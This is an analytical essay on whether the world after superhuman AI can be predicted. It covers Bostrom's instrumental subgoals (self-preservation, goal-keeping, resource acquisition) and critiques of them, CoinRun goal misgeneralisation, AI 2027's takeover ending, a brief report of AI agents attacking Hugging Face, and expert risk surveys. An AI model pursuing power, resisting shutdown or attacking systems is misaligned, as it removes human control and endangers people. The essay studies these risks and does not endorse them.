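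### A wall or a fog?

Robin Hanson, the economist who thinks even a small group of survivors could rebuild civilisation, criticised Vinge's animal comparisons in a 1998 debate about the essay. He argued that a goldfish can't understand people because it can't think abstractly at all, not because it is a certain distance below us on a scale of intelligence. Humans can think abstractly, have a language general enough to express almost anything, and can work in groups to manage systems that no single member understands. He therefore expected the future after superhuman AI to get gradually harder to predict the further ahead we look, as the future always does, with no sudden point at which prediction becomes impossible.

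Hanson makes a good case that people could understand much of what superhuman minds did, given time and a patient explanation, but predicting it would be harder. A student can follow a proof that she would never have found. A tenth-century scholar might have learned how a nuclear reactor works but could hardly have foreseen one, though human minds alone made the advances in between. Hanson's argument is a serious objection to the flatworm comparison, but it is little help in making forecasts now.

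The physicist Michael Nielsen, whom Yampolskiy quotes, thought it "ridiculous" to say that people can't make useful predictions about a world dominated by AI. A useful prediction only has to give some futures a higher probability than others, and physics already excludes many. If Einstein's theory of relativity is right, for example, no machine will send a signal faster than light. But Nielsen was much less sure that anyone could predict political and economic institutions, which are what most people want to know about.

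In comments that Yampolskiy also quotes, Bostrom proposed a way to predict more. People will build the first superintelligence, so they should be able to influence its values, and it could then use its advanced technology to make the world conform to those values. Predicting the result would require predicting only what its makers will value, and there may be fairly few plausible candidates. This is an improvement because it requires a forecast about human beings rather than superhuman minds. But it assumes that developers can give a system the values they intend, and the CoinRun researchers trained a program to reach a coin, only to find that it had learned to run to the right.

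Yudkowsky and his colleague Marcello Herreshoff suggested predicting the consequences of running an agent by inspecting its design. This approach suits Deep Blue, whose programmers wrote down how it should evaluate a position. It is harder with today's systems because developers train them rather than writing their goals into the code.

Bostrom's later essay makes the more general point that predictability is a matter of degree, and he counts ruling out even one scenario as some predictability. He adds that the distant future is not always harder to predict than the near future. In his example, a traveller's arrival is easier to predict than her progress, but this depends on our knowing where she is going. To make a similar prediction about superhuman AI, we would need to know its goals or find a physical or economic limit that it would reach whatever its goals were.

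Michael Crow and Daniel Sarewitz argued that, to prepare for nanotechnology, society needs resilient institutions and a capacity to learn from experience rather than accurate predictions. Bostrom replied that these also depend on prediction. Experience is useful only if the future resembles the past in the right ways, and you can't build a resilient institution without some idea of what it will have to withstand. If Vinge's wall were completely opaque, this kind of preparation would therefore fail too.

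Vinge didn't treat the world after superhuman AI as completely unpredictable. He listed human extinction among the possible results, and he thought people were still free to set initial conditions that would make the outcome less hostile to them. He admitted that it might not be clear which conditions to set. But trying to choose them only makes sense if we can know something about what follows.

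### Forecasts over twenty-five years

There is surprisingly little evidence on how well people make long-range forecasts, even when superhuman AI isn't there to complicate matters. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) looked for studies that had checked large collections of forecasts made at least ten years ahead, and he also commissioned a new study. He concluded that it was difficult to learn much from any of them.

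Many of the old forecasts were too vague to check. One from 1964 was that automation would advance to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, and it is unclear whether a chess program would count. Others were precise, such as a 1980 forecast that world population would reach 6.35 billion in 2000, when the true figure was about 6.1 billion. But forecasters seldom said how confident they were, and the studies seldom compared their forecasts with those from a simple method, such as extending the existing trend. Without such a comparison, a good record may only mean that the questions were easy.

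Muehlhauser thought the psychologist Philip Tetlock's work came closest to avoiding these faults. People often cite Tetlock's earlier research as evidence that expert accuracy falls towards chance within five years. Muehlhauser found that the drop was smaller than he had assumed. He also noted that when Tetlock published those results in 2005, only a few of the ten-year forecasts and none of the 25-year ones had come due.

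In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 for 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. By 2022, the outcomes of most of the 25-year forecasts were known too. Participants estimated the probability that various countries would declare and test nuclear weapons. In 1997 they also estimated the probability of changes to national borders. The researchers chose things that change slowly to give the forecasters "a sporting chance". Participants counted as specialists if they had postgraduate training in the subject and saw it as central to their profession.

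The accuracy score is the chance that a randomly chosen forecast for a country that acquired nuclear weapons was higher than a randomly chosen forecast for a country that didn't. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgement scores 1. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, report that the specialists scored 0.98 over five years and 0.97 over twenty-five, while the other forecasters fell from 0.93 to 0.89. On borders, scores fell from 0.86 to 0.75 and specialists had no clear advantage.

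The table gives some of the average 25-year forecasts for nuclear weapons.

| Country | Declared and tested a weapon by the deadline | Specialists' forecast | Other forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | Yes | 75% | 54% |
| North Korea | Yes | 72% | 52% |
| Pakistan | Yes | 71% | 51% |
| Iran | No | 52% | 46% |
| Iraq | No | 37% | 49% |
| Saudi Arabia | No | 6% | 14% |
| Taiwan | No | 1% | 7% |

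The results are impressive, but they rest on three countries. India and Pakistan held their tests in 1998, only a year after the second round of forecasts, and North Korea followed in 2006. Most of the later years therefore tested only whether forecasters were right to expect no further change. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge other weaknesses, including small samples, a flawed probability scale and little time for participants to think. They also calculated that a nuclear war before 2022 would have eliminated the specialists' advantage.

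The political scientist Daniel Treisman's explanation of the results suggests that people who can see 25 years ahead in world politics may still not be able to see past the arrival of superhuman AI. He thinks predictability depends on how regular the underlying causes are. A government needs certain materials, skills and motives to build a nuclear bomb, and specialists can check for them, whereas borders change for many unrelated reasons. Poast (2023), in *Prediction in international relations is hard sometimes*, adds that the subject of nuclear weapons is so technical that a well-informed outsider will almost certainly miss something important.

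This account supports Bostrom, since it implies that distance in time is not the main obstacle to forecasting. But superhuman AI might change the causes. A country that could not build a bomb in 1997 because it lacked the engineers might no longer need them. Variables that used to change slowly might also start to change quickly. None of the participants had to forecast a world in which a new kind of agent made the decisions, so their success is weak evidence about how well people would forecast one.

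Etel Solingen, another political scientist, suspects that the non-specialists reasoned from a general theory that any state able to build a nuclear bomb eventually will, because it has no world government to protect it and can't fully trust its allies. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that there might be as many as 25 nuclear powers, but by 2023 there were nine. Tetlock and colleagues list eight countries that were risks according to the theory but did not acquire the bomb. The non-specialists gave higher probabilities than the specialists to six of them, probably because the specialists paid more attention to domestic politics and sanctions. A forecaster who deduces what superhuman AI will do from what any rational agent would want is reasoning in much the same way, and nobody yet has a specialist's knowledge of superhuman AI.

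## What can still be said about the world after superhuman AI

A beginner at chess can predict that the champion will win because the beginner knows what chess players are trying to do. People who forecast the world after superhuman AI have looked for an equally dependable starting point. Some start from what almost any agent would need, others from the laws of physics or the history of economic growth, and a few write the future as a story. Each method yields some predictions, but most give little indication of how people would fare.

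### What would almost any machine need?

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argues that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. For example, a superintelligence might care only about counting the grains of sand on a beach. He describes three ways to predict something about a superintelligence even though its final goal could be almost anything.

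One way to predict what a superhuman AI would do is to look at its design. If its developers manage to give it a lasting goal, it should pursue that goal, and more resourcefully the more intelligent it is. But a program trained to play the game CoinRun shows that training can produce a different goal from the one developers intended.

Another approach is to ask what the machine inherits from humans. An emulation of a particular person's brain might keep that person's motives even after becoming far more intelligent, though Bostrom warns that copying or enhancing the mind could corrupt them. Today's leading systems instead learn from human writing, so they know a great deal about what people value, but a machine can know this without sharing those values.

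The third way requires no knowledge of the agent's final goal. Some subgoals are useful for almost any goal, so an intelligent agent will probably adopt them. Bostrom names five and admits exceptions to each.

| Subgoal | Why it is useful | When it might not be |
|---|---|---|
| Staying in existence | The agent can go on working towards its goal | A program with many copies need not protect any one of them |
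| Keeping its final goals | A future self with other goals would abandon the present ones | Changing a goal might win the trust of a partner |
| Becoming more intelligent | It will make better decisions | It can get reliable advice from others |
| Better technology | It gets more from the same materials | Development costs more than the result is worth |
| More resources | Almost every project uses matter and energy | Rivals already control what is within reach |

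On this view, even a modest goal could be dangerous. A machine whose goal was to make exactly 32 paperclips could make them and then keep acquiring equipment to check the count, as long as the extra checks had no downside. Bostrom doesn't claim that we could foresee how a superintelligence would pursue these subgoals, since it might use undiscovered physics.

### Useful to have, but worth pursuing?

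In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow objects that something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. A billion dollars would help him achieve many of his goals, but he isn't trying to become a billionaire, because the attempt would take too much time and probably fail. A machine whose only goal was to bring you milk as soon as possible would be foolish to make itself smarter first.

He then asks what we could predict about a machine if its desires were chosen at random from all possible desires. In a simplified example, the machine must choose between two doors. The left door leads to outcome A, while the right door lets it choose later between B and C. Each outcome is equally likely to be its favourite, so there is a two in three chance that it will choose the right door.

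Gallow accepts that there is a bias of this kind towards choices that leave more choices for later. He also finds biases towards leaving less to chance and towards protecting present desires, which supports one of Bostrom's five subgoals. He finds none towards survival, self-improvement, technology or resources as such. A machine with random desires may prefer a future in which somebody has switched it off as readily as one in which it is still running. He points out that random desires are a strange assumption, because training a machine for a task presumably makes it more likely to want to do that task. He grants the assumption to show that even then the argument supports much less than Bostrom concluded.

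Tarsney (2025) offers a partial defence in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* He proves that no general notion of power can rank every set of options unless we know something about the agent's goals. If one door led to outcome A or B and another to C or D, for example, we would have no reason to expect the agent to prefer either door. But the prediction that an agent will seek power is more reliable when the agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. If one door leads to a single outcome and the other to a free choice among 99 others, the agent has a 99% chance of taking the second door. The argument is therefore weakest for an AI system doing an ordinary job among many rivals, and strongest for a superintelligence that nobody can oppose.

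Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, thinks that even a general tendency to seek power would not be enough to predict catastrophe. One would also have to show that machines would pursue it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Most people want money, but few would rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they also care about other people and the law. A machine with several goals might hold back for similar reasons.

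Thorstad adds that language models understand such reasons quite well. When he told GPT-4o to imagine it was a superintelligence with the sole aim of curing cancer quickly, it refused to give everyone tumours to speed up the research. This is weak evidence, because a model's answer in a conversation may not match what it does when it acts on its own. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 could almost certainly have explained why they shouldn't. Thorstad is right that no known failure of training comes close to the degree of misalignment the argument requires. But the known failures come from systems that are far from superhuman, so they can't settle how a superhuman one would behave.

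AI researchers are also unsure. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked them about eleven traits that some leading AI systems might have by 2043. "Take actions to attain power" was the only trait the median respondent thought less likely than not. More than four fifths of respondents thought such systems would probably find unexpected ways to achieve their goals.

### What physics rules out

Physical limits apply to any AI, whatever its goals. The nearest star beyond the sun is a little over four light years away, so a probe would take more than four years to reach it, and news of its arrival would take more than four years to return. Bostrom expects that a superintelligence without rivals would probably send out self-copying probes. Its territory would be a sphere growing at some fraction of the speed of light, until the accelerating expansion of the universe carried everything else out of reach.

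This means its resources could not keep doubling at regular intervals. The volume of a sphere that expands at a steady speed is proportional to the cube of its age, so it doubles each time its age grows by 26% (the cube root of 2 is about 1.26). After a hundred years of expansion, the next doubling takes 26 years, and after a thousand it takes 260.

Growth on Earth would reach limits sooner. People use roughly 20 terawatts of power, while sunlight reaches the planet at about 173,000 terawatts. If energy use grew by 2% a year, it would match all of that sunlight in about 460 years. At 30% a year, it would take about 35 years. Economic growth that fast would soon have to move into space, use much less energy for each unit of output, or stop.

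However, the sphere would expand at the same speed whether it contained paperclips or flourishing cities, and no physical law requires a machine to expand at all. Physical limits on how large the future could be, or how fast it could grow, therefore give no reason to expect a good one.

### Hanson's growth modes

An economist can try to predict how fast output would grow without knowing any machine's goals. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (1998) fits a curve to estimates of world output over two million years and describes history as a series of "modes", each with a steady doubling time. For comparison, he adds the much older growth in animal brain size.

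| Mode | Doubling time | When it became dominant | Speed compared with the previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brain size | 34 million years | 550 million BC | – |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | about 150 times |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BC | about 250 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | about 140 times |

Industry's doubling time is 6.3 years, or about 329 weeks. If the next mode is faster by one of these same factors, 250 or 140, its doubling time would be 1.3 or 2.3 weeks. An economy that doubled every two weeks would be 67 million times larger after a year.

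The result depends heavily on how Hanson combines the modes. He also fitted a simpler model, which had an average error of 1.8% instead of 1.7%. In that model, the next doubling time could be anything from under three weeks to four years. His preferred model also predicts dates poorly. If the industrial mode had lasted for as many doublings as hunting or farming, the next mode would have arrived in 1976 or 1996.

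The world economy has not come close to doubling every 6.3 years, which would require growth of nearly 12% a year. According to Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, world output took 19 years to double, from 2000 to 2019. Hanson attributes the slower growth to the change from farming to industry being gradual and still under way. In a later version of the paper, Hanson (2000) says only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a much faster growth mode within a century.

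AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* finds it unclear whether forecasters should rely on the very long trend of accelerating growth or the recent trend of stagnation. That caution is appropriate, because there are so few past transitions to learn from and ancient population figures are partly guesswork.

A stronger case for explosive growth is based on why growth used to accelerate. For most of history, a larger economy fed more people, more people had more ideas, and those ideas made the economy larger. The loop weakened when people in rich countries began to have fewer children. Machines that can replace human workers might restore it, because a company can spend its profits building more of them.

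The economists Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reviewed this argument in 2023, asking whether AI could make the world economy grow about ten times as fast as it does now. After considering nine objections, they concluded that this is plausible if AI can replace human labour broadly, but that nobody should be highly confident of it. They were particularly unsure about regulation and physical bottlenecks.

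In a 2023 survey of AI researchers by Grace and colleagues, the median respondent gave a 20% chance that technological progress would speed up dramatically within two years of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), and an 80% chance that it would within thirty years.

### The last few tasks

The main objection to explosive growth is that essential work that machines can't do limits how much an economy can produce. Suppose that producing one unit of everything people buy takes ten hours of work, and that machines learn to do nine of those hours instantly and for free. The tenth, perhaps a court hearing or a nurse's visit, still requires a person. If all the workers move to that remaining work, they can produce ten times as much as before, but no more, however intelligent the machines become.

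| Share of the work that machines take over | Most that output can rise | Average growth if this takes 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 3.5% a year |
| 90% | 10 times | 12% a year |
| 99% | 100 times | 26% a year |
| 100% | No limit from human labour | No limit from human labour |

In the second row, output grows very fast for twenty years. After that, it can rise only as fast as people get better at the remaining tenth of the work or machines take over more of it. The objection therefore rules out endless acceleration for as long as some essential work needs people, but it still allows a huge boom.

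The cap also depends on how willing customers are to do without the scarce service. The table assumes that everyone needs all ten parts in fixed proportions. If people would accept a machine nurse, or fewer visits and more of everything else, the cap would be higher. The Nobel-winning economist William Nordhaus treated this kind of substitution as the central question when he looked for early signs of an economic singularity. Most of his tests suggested that one was not near, but his data predate current AI systems.

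Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones showed in 2017 that automation's effect on economic growth depends on which work machines take over. In some of their models, automation spreads forever while growth stays steady, because spending shifts towards the work that is hardest to improve. In others, machines take over research completely and output becomes infinite in a finite time. Infinite output is physically impossible, but the models' results differ so much that a forecaster has to specify what machines still can't do.

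Newer models include both forces but still give different forecasts. In GATE, which Epoch AI released in 2025, spending on chips lets machines do more tasks, which raises output and pays for more chips. With its standard settings, growth becomes explosive before machines can do every task. Those settings also imply that the world should already be investing tens of trillions of dollars in AI, far more than it is, so the model is better at showing what an ideal planner would do than what companies will do. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti instead fitted a model to the past effects of automation in the United States. They expect growth to accelerate over several decades, but so slowly that output in 2040 would be only a few per cent higher than otherwise.

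A model of economic output also doesn't show who receives that output. Machines that built more machines could double an economy every month while the people in it had nothing to sell.

### Futures written as stories

A written scenario can include what growth models leave out, such as governments, rival companies and mistakes. The best known is *AI 2027*, which the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo published with four co-authors in April 2025. In it, a fictional American company called OpenBrain automates programming in early 2027, then AI research, and has superintelligence by about the end of the year. The scenario has two endings. In one, the company races a Chinese rival and its AI eventually kills nearly everyone. In the other, the company slows down and regains control of its AI, and a small committee ends up with enormous power.

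Readers can check the scenario by Kokotajlo and his colleagues, which is its advantage. But it depends on AI research being able to sustain its own acceleration, which the evidence doesn't yet show. It also contains so many details that it can't come true exactly as written. Kokotajlo and his colleagues know this and present it as one plausible path.

In early 2026, the group graded its own predictions for 2025. It found that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as in the story, while most of the predictions that were harder to measure were on schedule. At 65% of the story's pace, programming would be automated about 35 months after publication instead of 23, in early 2028. The group's record is respectable for such bold predictions, but it only covers the years before superhuman AI, so it doesn't test whether either ending is realistic.

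Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI could produce a century of technological progress in ten years, and asks what decisions people would then face, without predicting a single course of events. The calculation starts from growth in research effort. Human effort grows by about 4% a year, while the effective number of AI researchers that companies could run might grow 25-fold in a year. If the two were equal at the start of a year, the total would be about 13 times as large at the end of it.

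Discoveries don't increase in proportion to research effort, because ideas get harder to find and some experiments take time. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* accepts that mathematics and computer science would speed up more than drug development or particle physics. It also assumes that recent trends will continue until AI's total research effort matches humanity's, which is far from certain.

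The argument is more convincing about human institutions, which would speed up much less. If everything in the twentieth century had happened ten times as fast, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had about 20 minutes to answer an ultimatum. A government might have months to decide who may own resources in space, what rights digital minds should have, or how to stop a small group from using AI to seize power. Solving the technical problem of controlling AI wouldn't settle these questions. The argument is useful even to someone who expects only a fraction of the predicted acceleration.

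In *AI as Normal Technology*, also from 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor by contrast expect AI to change the economy over decades, with people remaining in control and more jobs consisting of supervising machines. They distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into useful products and getting people to adopt them. Factories, for example, took decades to benefit much from electricity because their owners had to redesign the buildings and reorganise the work.

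Slow adoption elsewhere wouldn't keep AI companies from building superhuman AI, but Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that machines will greatly outperform well-equipped people at tasks such as forecasting world events. So they are partly predicting that superhuman AI, as defined here, won't arrive soon, rather than predicting what would follow it.

Members of both groups confirmed this in a joint article later that year. They agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until much stronger systems existed, and that such systems would not be normal if companies built and deployed them in the near future. Much of the apparent dispute about the world after superhuman AI is therefore about whether that world is close.

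### What experts expect

Müller and Bostrom asked respondents to assume that HLMI would exist and to divide 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity. The table shows the average answers.

| Group | Extremely good | On balance good | Neutral | On balance bad | Existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory conference | 17% | 24% | 23% | 17% | 18% |
| AGI conferences | 28% | 25% | 12% | 12% | 24% |
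| Greek AI association | 31% | 30% | 20% | 13% | 6% |
| Most cited researchers | 20% | 40% | 19% | 13% | 8% |
| All | 24% | 28% | 17% | 13% | 18% |

The average for existential catastrophe is as high as 18% largely because the AGI conference participants were the largest group and gave the highest figure. If each group had counted equally, the average would have been 14%. Both figures are means, which a few very pessimistic people can raise considerably. Such worries are much older than the survey. In Donald Michie's 1973 poll, about half of those who answered thought the risk of machines taking over human affairs was negligible, and most of the others called it substantial.

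The 2023 AI Impacts survey asked far more people a similar question. Grace and colleagues found that 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. The median respondent gave a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, and the mean was 9%. Nearly half of those who thought good outcomes more likely still gave an extremely bad one at least a 5% chance.

Changing the wording of the question produced inconsistent estimates. One group gave a median 5% chance that advances in AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Another group gave a median 10% chance that this would happen because humans couldn't control AI. The second figure should not be higher, since losing control is only one way AI could cause such a disaster, but naming a cause probably made the disaster easier to imagine.

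A study that Grace and colleagues cite found an even larger effect. College graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the researchers asked, and were much lower when the question included examples of other very unlikely events. AI researchers are more used to small probabilities, but the percentages in all these surveys still depend partly on how the question is asked.

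### Two per cent or twelve

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 2.13% chance that AI would cause a global catastrophe by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 12%. For human extinction caused by AI, their figures were 0.38% and 3%. Participants had months to discuss such questions in teams and could win prizes for good explanations, but the two groups' forecasts stayed far apart.

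Part of the gap is about timing. After the tournament, some participants answered further questions that assumed AGI would exist by 2070, and Hadshar compares their answers with their earlier forecasts.

| Chance of human extinction | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Caused by AI, by 2100 | 0.225% | 2% |
| By 2100, if AGI exists by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
| By 2200, if AGI exists by 2070 | 3% | 7% |

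The experts' figure is nine times the superforecasters' in the first row, but little more than twice as high in the last. These ratios are rough, because the later questions didn't specify that AI had to be the cause and only about twenty experts answered them. Still, they suggest that the superforecasters doubted that AI would arrive and do its damage this century more than they doubted that it could ever be so dangerous.

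The remaining disagreement was hard to settle by discussion. Sceptics argued that killing everyone would be extremely difficult, because people would defend themselves and millions live in remote places. Others replied that an AI might have many ways to do it and need to succeed only once. No experiment in 2022 could have decided between them. The scoring didn't force anyone to agree either. For dates after 2030, it rewarded participants for predicting what other participants would say, which they could do correctly while still thinking those answers were wrong.

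The Forecasting Research Institute later tried again with two smaller groups, one worried about AI and one sceptical, who spent several weeks examining each other's arguments. Their estimates for this century barely changed. They agreed much more about the next thousand years, over which both groups saw a substantial chance of a very bad outcome from AI.

It isn't obvious whether to believe superforecasters or AI experts. Superforecasters have a good record, but mostly on political and economic questions that resolve within a year or two. AI experts know the technology better, but people who already worry about AI may be more likely to study it. The participants who best predicted other people's answers also gave lower estimates of risk. The top fifth of experts on this measure, only five people, put the chance of catastrophe by 2100 at 3%. Hadshar adds that superforecasters may have been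 good only at predicting other superforecasters, whom they often know.

Published estimates of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI within about a century range from 0.0005% to the philosopher Toby Ord's 10%, though definitions vary. Such a wide range is a poor basis for any single number. People who disagree about the risk can still agree to some extent about what to do. When asked how to spend an extra $10,000 on reducing existential risks, both superforecasters and experts gave AI the largest share.

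The next few years may not bring the groups much closer. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by a panel under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, AI progress could plausibly slow or level off by 2030, continue at its present pace, or accelerate dramatically because AI speeds up AI research. If 2030 passes without a catastrophe, neither group will have learned much about the other's judgement, because both were almost certain that AI wouldn't cause one by then. The superforecasters put the chance at 0.01% and the experts at 0.35%.
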